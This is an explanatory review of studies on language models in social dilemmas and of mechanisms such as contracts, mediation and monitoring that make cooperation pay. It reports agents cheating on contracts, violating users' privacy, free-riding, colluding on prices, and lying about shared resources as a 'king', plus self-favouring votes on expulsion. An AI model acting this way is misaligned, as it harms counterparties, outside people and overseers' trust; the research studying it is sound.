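Most studies of language models in social dilemmas test a model as its developer released it, without further fine-tuning. The researchers describe a game to the model in words and record its choices. Many models cooperate often in these tests, but frequent cooperation isn't always a sign of moral behaviour. Some models kept paying into a common fund even when the money could not help anyone.

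### How a language model plays

The researcher writes a prompt that contains the player's role, the rules, a record of earlier rounds and a request for a move. The model answers in words, and a program extracts the move, calculates the payoffs and adds both to the next prompt. Unlike a Q-learning agent, the model doesn't change as it plays, so it can respond to earlier rounds only if the prompt includes them.

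The prompt may also contain a goal. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has two versions of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and both instruct the model to maximise its points. One version labels the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other describes them as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. A model that defects in either version may just be following its instructions. Without a stated goal, the model has to infer what its character wants. Its choices are then better evidence of its own tendencies, but they may also reflect a guess about what the researcher expects.

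### MoralSim

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* introduced MoralSim, a simulation without a stated goal. The model plays John, who deals with one other person, Kate. Each month it chooses an action, finds out what Kate did and writes down any lessons. Its prompt includes its memories of the past three months. The researchers placed the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in three moral settings:

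- **Contractual reporting.** John and Kate are business partners who have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. Either can under-report.
- **Privacy protection.** They run rival AI companies. Each can train its product on people's private emails and chats or, in the public goods game, pay too little into a fund that protects users' privacy.
- **Green production.** They sell rival household cleaners that they advertise as environmentally safe. Each can use a cheaper, harmful formula or pay too little towards a shared facility that makes an ingredient safe.

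A fourth, neutral version has no moral story. In the prisoner's dilemma about privacy, a month with 88 new users gives each company 44 if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both violate it, a scandal shrinks the market to 60 users, and each company gets 30.

Kate was a simple program that either always cooperated or always defected. In half the conditions, John would go bankrupt if his payoff in any month fell below 20. The two games, four settings and two versions of Kate, each with and without the risk of bankruptcy, made 32 conditions. Each of the nine models played every condition five times.

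The researchers' "morality score" is the share of rounds in which a model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the share of the required money that it paid. They also scored payoffs from 0, the least a model could have earned given Kate's moves, to 100, the most. Six of the nine models scored as follows:

| Model | Morality score, neutral | Morality score, moral settings | Payoff, neutral | Payoff, moral settings |
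|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 67.7 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 79.8 | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 66.3 | 43.1 |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 99.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 100.0 | 91.5 |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral settings than in the neutral one. None cooperated consistently, and average cooperation rates in the moral settings ranged from 7.9% to 76.3%.

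The payoff scores add little information because defecting is the dominant action in both games, so each model's two scores add up to roughly 100. The cost of respecting privacy is easier to see in a single month. With 88 users and a rival that respects privacy, a company that also respects privacy earns 44 instead of 66, a third less.

The threat of bankruptcy made every model less cooperative on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet always respected privacy when its rival did too and bankruptcy was impossible. When bankruptcy was possible, it respected privacy in only 1.7% of rounds against the same rival, even though in a month with 88 users, doing so would have brought it 44, far above the bankruptcy threshold of 20.

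Most models cooperated most under the contract and least when users' privacy was at stake. The contract protects only John's partner, while the other two settings involve harm to people outside the game. The researchers suggest the models cooperated more with a partner than with a competitor. If so, loyalty to the other player influenced the models more than harm to outsiders did.

### Does morality require unconditional cooperation?

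The morality score for cooperating is the same for a Kate who always defects as for a Kate who never defects. Whether that is fair depends on the setting and the moral theory.

In the prompts for the public goods game, the players equally split only what they put in, so the multiplier is 1. Contributing moves money from one player to the other without creating any, so this isn't a social dilemma. Any moral reason to contribute has to come from the contract or from the interests of outsiders.

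Suppose that John has earned 93 and Kate 78, and that Kate reports nothing, as in one of the published examples. John's choice then has these results:

| | John ends with | Kate ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **John reports 93** | 46.5 | 124.5 | 171 |
| **John reports 0** | 93 | 78 | 171 |

A utilitarian who counts only the partners' money is indifferent, since the total is the same. Maximin and equality both favour reporting nothing. A deontologist could argue that Kate's breach releases John from his duty to pay but not from his duty to tell the truth. MoralSim doesn't let him report 93 and openly refuse to hand it over. The morality score matches the view that John must keep his promise whatever Kate does.

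In the public goods version of the contract, without the threat of bankruptcy, all nine models reported at least 98% of their earnings to an honest partner. With a dishonest partner, GPT-4o still reported everything, while Qwen3-235B reported 17% and DeepSeek-R1 reported 10%. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, which had the lowest morality scores, therefore kept this contract until their partner broke it, which many people would consider reasonable.

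Their behaviour is harder to defend in the prisoner's dilemma version of the same contract. There, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported zero to an honest partner in every round. A utilitarian who counted only the partners' money would again be indifferent, because one-sided cheating leaves the total at 88. But such cheating violates maximin, equality and the duty to keep promises. The researchers suggest that the prompt may have made cheating look legitimate by listing it as an option and stating what it would earn.

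In the privacy setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average fell from 100% with a respectful rival to 25% with one that violated privacy. Such reciprocity can be fair between partners, but the rival's misconduct is a weaker excuse here, because taking users' emails in response punishes people who have not broken any agreement.

GPT-4o did the reverse, respecting privacy 75% of the time when its rival did not and 40% of the time when its rival did. The 40% is an average of two runs in which it always respected privacy and three in which it never did.

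### Contributing when it helps nobody

Newer models have superseded all nine of these, and tests of newer models give mixed results. In *CoopEval* (2026), a study of cooperation mechanisms, recent models mostly defected when no mechanism was in place. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.88 out of 1 when it played a copy of itself, but averaged 0.67 with 14 other models. GPT-5.2 scored 0.63 with a copy of itself and averaged 0.59 with other models. Scores fell most in the prisoner's dilemma, where one player's defection prevents mutual cooperation, so a model's score can fall even if its own choices stay the same.

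*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against treating cooperation as morality. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps their remaining units. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). The group therefore does better on average by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5. When p is 0, there is no disaster to prevent, and any contribution is wasted.

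The researchers had copies of the same model play together, with ten games in each condition. They first used a prompt that called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group must reach the target. They then tried neutral wording, and finally added that the player should care only about its own final payoff. The average contributions at zero risk were these:

| Model | Climate wording | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, selfish goal |
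|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models contributed even though contributing benefited nobody. Concern for the other players can't explain this, and neither can caution, because there was no risk. A study that reported only cooperation rates would have counted these wasted contributions in the models' favor.

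The prompt said that the group must reach the target, but neutral wording hardly changed the result, so that instruction probably does not explain the models' contributions. Most of the models contributed much less only when given a selfish goal, which suggests that without one they assumed the task was to contribute a fair share. Huynh and colleagues did not test a goal of helping the group, so it is unclear whether the models contributed less because the goal was selfish or because it was explicit.

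Four of the models also contributed nearly the same amount at every risk level above zero. Yet in separate questions, three of these four could usually identify which strategy had the higher payoff, and their answers changed correctly with the risk. A model's good answers to questions about a dilemma are therefore weak evidence of how it will act in one.

### Failing to look ahead

Bad outcomes should be interpreted as carefully as cooperation. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes direct defection, free-riding, coordination failures and delayed collective harm. Agents that ruin a shared resource are clearly selfish only if they chose their own gain over the group's. They may instead have failed to foresee the damage or been unable to act together to prevent it.

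Language-based studies of the commons began with GovSim, a simulation in which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The five agents can therefore catch 10 tons each a month indefinitely, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, follow the same arithmetic.

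Groups of GPT-4o agents did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus groups did so in 46.7% of runs and GPT-4-turbo groups in 40%, while most of the other models never succeeded. The weakest models used up the resource in the first month and earned 20 units per agent. Each agent would have earned 120 units by taking 10 a month for the whole year.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain such losses, since each agent ended up much poorer. Piatti and colleagues tested the models separately on related skills. When a model had to choose a harvest on its own, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that were better at working out the sustainable limit from others' likely actions also made the resource last longer. This correlation supports the second explanation, although the models that did better may also differ in other ways.

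The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups lasted four months longer on average. The warning is based on Kant's question about everyone acting the same way, but it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to calculate. The agents may therefore have needed help with arithmetic as much as with ethics.

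Newer models still exhaust shared resources in some settings, as Guo and colleagues found with apples in their version of Harvest. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which overuse begins. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 acted as electricity users that had a surplus by day and needed power at night. They could draw on a shared reserve that replenished itself. They were instructed to keep their own service running, and they could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals.

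All three models preserved the reserve when its maximum replenishment rate covered their total needs, but overdrew it when needs exceeded that rate by 10% or 20%. In the 20% case, they requested an average of 1.21 times the maximum replenishment during the first 12 rounds. The reserve fell below its most productive level by rounds 5 to 7, after which the agents had less power for themselves.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a failure of coordination, but their calculations point at least as strongly to a lack of foresight. They found that users who cared only about their own service and did not coordinate would still have preserved the reserve if they gave reasonable weight to the future. The models behaved more like users who cared too little about later rounds.

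### Choosing one's own gain

The best evidence for selfish choice comes from models that explain their defection. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In every round, each agent first chose between two groups. In one, members could spend a token to give another member a token or to take away three. The other group had no rewards or punishments. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

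The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
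| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

People in an earlier experiment of this kind contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They used punishments more than rewards, whereas all the models preferred rewards. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Agents whose contributions declined over time appealed to free-riding and Nash equilibria more often than agents whose cooperation grew. These explanations fit the behaviour, though a written explanation may not reveal what caused a choice.

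*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found the same difference between GPT-4o and o1. In mixed groups of four, the reasoning model also made the group less cooperative, which reduced everyone's gains.

The evidence that reasoning makes models selfish is mixed. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode, and at high effort it contributed more than at low effort, although the high-effort result comes from a single run. In MoralSim, o3-mini cooperated about as often as the non-reasoning Llama 3.3. A model that reasons about its payoff may also be treating it as the object of the game. The free-riders did poorly too, since o1-mini's groups earned the least of the five in the table.

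*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some models withheld help even though they were told to cooperate and would have lost nothing by helping. In their private notes, these models described the task as a competition. Tiny incentives to help changed their behaviour. This wasn't free-riding in the usual sense, since the models had no loss to avoid. The researchers also tested competence separately and found that a lack of skill didn't explain the behaviour.

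Unequal power makes selfish choices more damaging. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested 11 models in a game in which four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to the original amount. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. In three versions, one agent moves last and sees what the others took. A boss has the same limit of $30 as everyone else, while a king can take everything that remains. In the last version, the king can also lie about the size of the pool. The table shows how often the pool survived for six of the models:

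| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 11 models, unequal power reduced survival by up to 87.3%. The more the powerful agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed.

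Even a selfish king has reason to hold back. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each and leave $75. If the king also takes $15, the king earns 5 + 15 = 20 and the pool recovers fully, so the king can do the same every round. Taking all $75 earns 25 once and nothing afterwards. A selfish king who plans ahead would wait until the last round to take everything, and the king did roughly that in the surviving runs Borah describes for GPT-4o and o3. The early collapses therefore reflect both selfishness and a lack of foresight.

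In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to be either selfish or collective, and asked them to devise strategies for three games and turn each strategy into a program. Using these programs, the researchers could run groups of up to 256 agents without consulting a model in every round.

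They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over. Total welfare ended at 4% of the possible range in the public goods game, 15% in a shared-resource game and 23% in a game in which at least half the players must contribute to avert a disaster. In groups of four, the figures were 65%, 91% and 57%. These results concern competition among strategies and don't show that the models are selfish when nobody asks them to be.

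The disaster game gives another reason to distrust cooperation rates. Once half the players have contributed, further contributions reduce the contributors' own payoffs and help nobody. Groups of only collective strategies contributed too much and did worse than mixed groups.

### Failing to act together

Some groups fail even though most of their members are willing to contribute. In Huynh and colleagues' game, Qwen3-235B usually contributed its fair share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of six copies reached the target in only 2% of games. When missing the target carried a 90% risk of losing all remaining units, each agent had contributed 18 units and could expect to keep 2.2 of its other 22. If all six had contributed 2 more, each would have kept 20 for certain.

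Qwen3-235B stopped as often when its contribution was needed as when it wasn't, so it seems to have reacted to the round number. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but groups of five of them and one Qwen3-235B agent succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents had aimed for exactly 120, which left no margin.

Agents' beliefs about one another can also affect how well they coordinate. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) added statements to GovSim prompts about how the agents regarded, trusted or influenced each other. Groups with entirely positive relations generally managed the fishery better than groups with entirely negative ones. However, positive statements improved some models' results and worsened others' compared with prompts that didn't mention relations.

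In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make their own rules. Five agents shared a GovSim fishery, and each needed seven units of fish per round. Any agent that ran out of food and savings dropped out for good. Agents could propose laws, written as short programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. The laws could limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families.

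When fish were plentiful, 75% of runs with self-government lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of runs without it. The evidence that self-government helped is suggestive, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In a harsher version, the sustainable catch gradually fell to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. No run succeeded without laws, and only 2.5% succeeded with them.

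The agents understood the shortage well enough to propose expelling a named member in 16.9% of their proposed laws, but only 1.6% of these expulsion laws passed. This is a failure to act together, but it may also reflect a moral objection to sacrificing a member. Judging the group by its survival rate would treat such an objection as a failure.

The objection was not stable. Rehm put the same expulsion law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when agents saw who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen in a later crisis and the preview named nobody. Agents also favoured themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when they would remove someone else and 3% of the time when they would remove Qwen itself. Yet adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Because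 the votes varied this much, a vote for self-sacrifice is poor evidence of a stable moral commitment.

Letting the models reason for longer raised the success rate in the harsher version from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did giving the community a treasury of 100 units, which it could share out by law. Rehm counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group has expelled someone. All 11 successes with longer reasoning involved expulsions, while 10 of the 11 with a treasury kept all five members.

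## Should the agents be changed or the rules of the game?

The fishing agents in Rehm's simulation wrote laws that could have saved their group, then voted them down. A designer could respond by building agents that care more about the group or by imposing rules that make defecting unprofitable. In 1980, Dawes found that proposed solutions to social dilemmas already ranged from dictatorship to appeals to conscience.

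### Three kinds of solution

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take a finer classification from social science. In a strategic solution, the players stay selfish but reciprocate, because cooperation benefits them in the long run. In a motivational solution, the players care at least partly about one another. A structural solution changes the rules of the game, for example by fining defectors.

With people, structural solutions are usually easy to distinguish from motivational ones. A parking fine makes blocking a driveway more expensive without making the driver care about the person who lives there. The distinction is harder to draw with learning agents, because a reward both changes the consequences of an action and determines what the agent pursues. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call the penalties in their civility game structural, but the moral rewards that Tennant and colleagues gave their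 agents work in much the same way. The difference is clearer once a language model has finished training, because the model keeps its moral training when it moves to another game, while a fine or contract applies only in the game that includes it.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* compares four cooperation mechanisms, which are additions to a game that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. It applies them to four games. The prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each one point lower than in the version used so far. The public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5.

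In the traveller's dilemma, each of two players names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. The best reply to 5 is 4, which earns 6. The same reasoning leads from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2, so two rational players end up with 2 each instead of 5.

In this version of the trust game, both players choose at the same time. If the first invests and the second shares the returns, they get 10 each. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the second gets 20 and the first gets nothing. The second player always does better by keeping the money, so the first has no reason to invest, and they get 4 each.

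Under **repetition**, the same players meet repeatedly. The models were shown the last three rounds and told there was an 80% chance of another, well above the 50% threshold for sustaining cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

With **reputation**, players get a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record. In the simpler version, the record covers only the partner's own games, so a player who defected to punish a cheat looks the same as a cheat. The fuller version also shows what the partner's earlier opponents had done before those games, so a careful player can tell punishment from cheating.

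**Mediation** lets players hand over their decision to a mediator that follows a published plan. For example, the mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player whose partner delegates gets 3 by delegating too, 2 by defecting alone and 1 by cooperating alone. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, as a selfish player would have done. Delegating therefore never gives a lower payoff than acting alone.

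**Contracts** attach payments to actions. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. The payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 then become:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row player defects** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating now yields 1 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation dominant. If both cooperate, nobody has to pay anything.

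The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each player then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

### What the theorem leaves open

*CoopEval* proves that under each of the four mechanisms, selfish players can reach in equilibrium any outcome that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. The threats that support this outcome are ones the players would have reason to carry out. For repetition and reputation, the result requires that another round be likely enough, and reputation also requires the fuller records.

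Players may still not reach the better outcome, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. With a contract, for instance, one signature has no effect, so a player who expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing. The theorem also doesn't require equal gains, so an outcome that gives one player slightly more than before and the other far more would satisfy it.

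Some familiar remedies fail the theorem's test. If players can only talk before the game, for example, their promises don't bind them and defecting still gives them a higher payoff. Yet in the experiment by Dawes and his colleagues, cooperation more than doubled when people could talk. People evidently have motives that these selfish players lack, such as a dislike of breaking their word.

### What six models did

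The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They tried every combination of models three times, except in the reputation condition, where partners had to change. In all, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

The scores below are average payoffs, not cooperation rates, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

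| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simpler records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

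Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Every prompt included an instruction to maximise their total points, so the score of 0.07 mainly shows that the models could follow it and is little evidence of their own dispositions. The instruction was reasonable for testing the mechanisms, which are supposed to work on selfish players. A similar instruction made most models stop contributing in Huynh and colleagues' experiment.

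Contracts had their clearest advantage in the public goods game, probably because a contract can charge only the free-rider. A player who instead punishes a free-rider by withholding a contribution also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong.

The poor results for reputation are harder to explain. Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, and fuller records made things worse, although in theory they should work better. The researchers suggest that models handle long histories badly. In a stag hunt, where the obstacle to cooperation is fear rather than greed, both kinds of reputation brought payoffs close to the maximum. Reputation may therefore help more in games where players need reassurance than in games where they are tempted to cheat.

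Mediation and contracts depended on at least one player proposing a good plan. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as profitable as not contributing, whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a sound mediator was available, which helps explain why contracts scored higher.

### When better-scoring models spread

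The researchers also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. They began with equal shares of the six models and applied a version of the replicator equation for 1,000 steps. The models' shares changed, but the models did not learn.

Competition eliminated most of the remaining cooperation in the original games, which had no mechanism to support it. The average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because more cooperative models such as GPT-4o became less common. Competition increased cooperation under the three mechanisms, with the score rising from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition and reaching 1.00 with mediation or contracts. The calculation assumes that users care only about points, so it would not apply if a customer chose a model because it was honest, or if a law banned the most profitable one.

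### The case for changing the rules

*CoopEval* calls its approach "morality-agnostic" because it can work even if no player cares about morality. The researchers object that moral prompts and training depend on well-meaning users and developers. A developer who wants a winning agent can skip the training, and that agent may then exploit the others, as the selfish agents did in Tennant and colleagues' experiments.

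The right rules can protect moral agents from this. Under the contract above, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 against a defector instead of 1, while the defector gets 2 instead of 4. The cooperative agent no longer needs to become suspicious, and its opponent has a selfish reason to cooperate.

Another argument is that testing agents separately can miss what they do together. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which two firms, each run by a language model, chose how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by taking one product each. The researchers compared no restrictions, a prompt that banned collusion, and a monitoring program with penalties. The program looked for signs of collusion in public market data and responded with a warning, then a fine, then suspension. Firms that stopped colluding could return to good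 standing.

Across 90 runs per condition, severe collusion fell from 50% without restrictions to 5.6% with monitoring and penalties. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. A selfish firm has reason to obey when

(probability of a penalty) × (size of the penalty) ≥ (gain from colluding)

If collusion earns a firm an extra 10 and carries a one-in-four chance of a penalty, the penalty must be at least 40 to offset the gain. The ban attached no cost to collusion.

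This is good evidence that penalties work better than instructions, but it doesn't settle the argument about moral training. The ban was text in a prompt, and the firms were still told to seek profit. A model trained on many examples to avoid harming customers might have behaved differently. A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), makes a broader case for outside rules, on the grounds that agents that pass tests individually can still drift into collusion when they interact.

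### What the rules can get wrong

Critics can reply that outside rules also depend on the good intentions of the people who write and enforce them. A contract is useful only if someone can collect the payments, and a mediator is useful only if the players trust it to follow its plan. Outside rules still have an advantage, because the operator of an online marketplace could apply them to every agent that trades there, including agents from careless developers. But an operator that takes a percentage of each sale may have little interest in keeping prices low.

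Rules that raise the total payoff can also divide it badly. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 on *CoopEval*'s scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Such scores were possible because players could pay each other. In the public goods game, Claude averaged less than it would have received if nobody had contributed, although this figure varied widely between repetitions. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

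The gap narrowed as better-scoring models spread, partly because the models that still defected became rarer. Payments also can't compensate for every loss. *CoopEval* gives the example of a person emotionally attached to an object that would be worth less to anyone who received it.

The most serious objection is that cooperation between players can harm people outside the game. The political economist Elinor Ostrom (2009) pointed out that mobs, gangs and cartels are forms of collective action, as charities are. The contract with a payment of 2 would work just as well for the two sellers who gain by keeping prices high, even though their buyers lose more than the sellers gain.

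One of *CoopEval*'s own games, the traveller's dilemma, has this problem. In the story that goes with it, the two players are sellers and the numbers they choose are prices, so they get the best possible score for cooperation when both charge the highest price. The models saw only the numbers, and the payoffs don't include a buyer. *CoopEval* warns that its mechanisms could help players collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used penalties for the opposite purpose, to stop two players from cooperating. The theorem covers only the players' payoffs, so it can't show which purpose is right.

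### Who writes the rules?

Letting the agents write their own rules would reduce dependence on an outside designer. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared this approach with rules found in advance by a computer search. In its public goods game, six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, received 10 tokens per round. Contributions to the shared pool were multiplied by 1.5, and a player could spend a token to take 3 from another player. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the poorest player.

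Some groups of agents proposed rules and voted on them every ten rounds. For others, the researchers used a language model to generate many sets of rules, tested them in simulations and kept those that worked best. The winning set required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish anyone who contributed less. Groups were scored on a combination of productivity, survival and harm, with a maximum of about 0.60. Those with the imposed rules averaged 0.47, while those that made their own averaged 0.38.

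The researchers then lowered the multiplier to 0.75 without changing the imposed rules. If all six agents contributed 10 tokens, the pool of 60 shrank to 45, and each agent got back 7.5. Refusing to contribute was now sensible, but the rules still required agents to contribute and to punish anyone who refused. Groups with the imposed rules scored 0.48, worse than both groups with no rules and groups that made their own, which scored 0.54.

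The self-governing agents could detect that the multiplier had changed, but they were weak at enforcement. They asked for minimum contributions, and some proposed a percentage penalty for low ones, but in 30 runs across three kinds of game they never proposed that members spend their own tokens to punish others. Such punishment is a public good, because everyone benefits when free-riders stop but only the punisher spends tokens. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules found by a search and letting the agents amend them. That would help when conditions change, though agents that tend to avoid enforcement might vote to remove it.

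Other researchers use a program to work out the rewards. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) recorded agents harvesting apples and scored how well each group coped with a disruption, based on consumption, remaining apples, inequality and hunger. They then used a program to infer a reward that would favour the behaviour in the higher-scoring recordings, and trained new agents with that reward. Combining it with the agents' individual rewards made the apples less likely to run out.

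The designers had chosen what to measure and how to combine the measures, although nobody had to write the final reward by hand. They used the harmonic mean, which is low if any one measure is low. Four measures of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57. This favours a group that does tolerably on every measure over one that does very well on most and badly on one. The choice is moral as well as mathematical, and people who disagree with it would want a different reward.

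Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, dispense with a central authority during play. Their agents adjust one another's rewards as follows:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it earned.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that amount from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. Both agents adjust their rewards by the difference. With several neighbours, the lowest difference counts.

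Suppose a defector earns 4 against a cooperator whose recent average is 1. The difference is −3, so the defector's reward falls to 1 and the cooperator's rises to 4. If both players earn 3 and have averaged 3, their rewards don't change. Defecting against a cooperator therefore earns less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, which removes the temptation to defect.

The adjustment also grows with the payoffs. A contract with a fixed payment of 2 would fail if all the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma tripled, because defecting would then bring an extra 3. But the designers still chose the formula, and the agents have to report their earnings honestly. An agent that earned more through skill would have to pay its less successful neighbours even if it had not exploited them.

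### Cooperating only because it pays

In *CoopEval*, models mostly explained their decisions by citing their own payoffs or the best response to a rational opponent. They almost never mentioned inequality or social norms. Moral theories differ on how much this matters.

A utilitarian doesn't object to a selfish motive that produces good results, as long as the effects on outsiders are counted. The motive matters only because it affects what the agent will do in other situations. Models that did well with a contract defected without one, so a utilitarian would worry about every situation the contract doesn't cover.

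Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but out of self-interest rather than duty, so the action has no moral worth. Kant thought self-interested people could still be governed, and wrote in 1795 that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent enough. A Kantian could therefore welcome contracts between selfish agents as a form of law while denying that the contracts make the agents moral.

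A virtue ethicist would also say that an agent that shares to avoid a fine isn't generous. But Aristotle thought good laws could make citizens better by giving them good habits. The models in *CoopEval* could not form such habits because their training had already ended. Training a model in games with contracts might give it a lasting habit of cooperation, or it might only teach the model to check for a contract before cooperating.

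On Gauthier's theory, even a straightforward maximiser cooperates once an enforceable contract makes cooperation the dominant action, so no moral constraint is needed. Constrained maximisers are valuable where nobody can enforce such a contract.

A seller that cared about buyers could also help by refusing to sign the contract for high prices. Because the contract needs every signature, one refusal would block it. The seller and its rival would each lose a profit of 1, and the buyers would keep 4.
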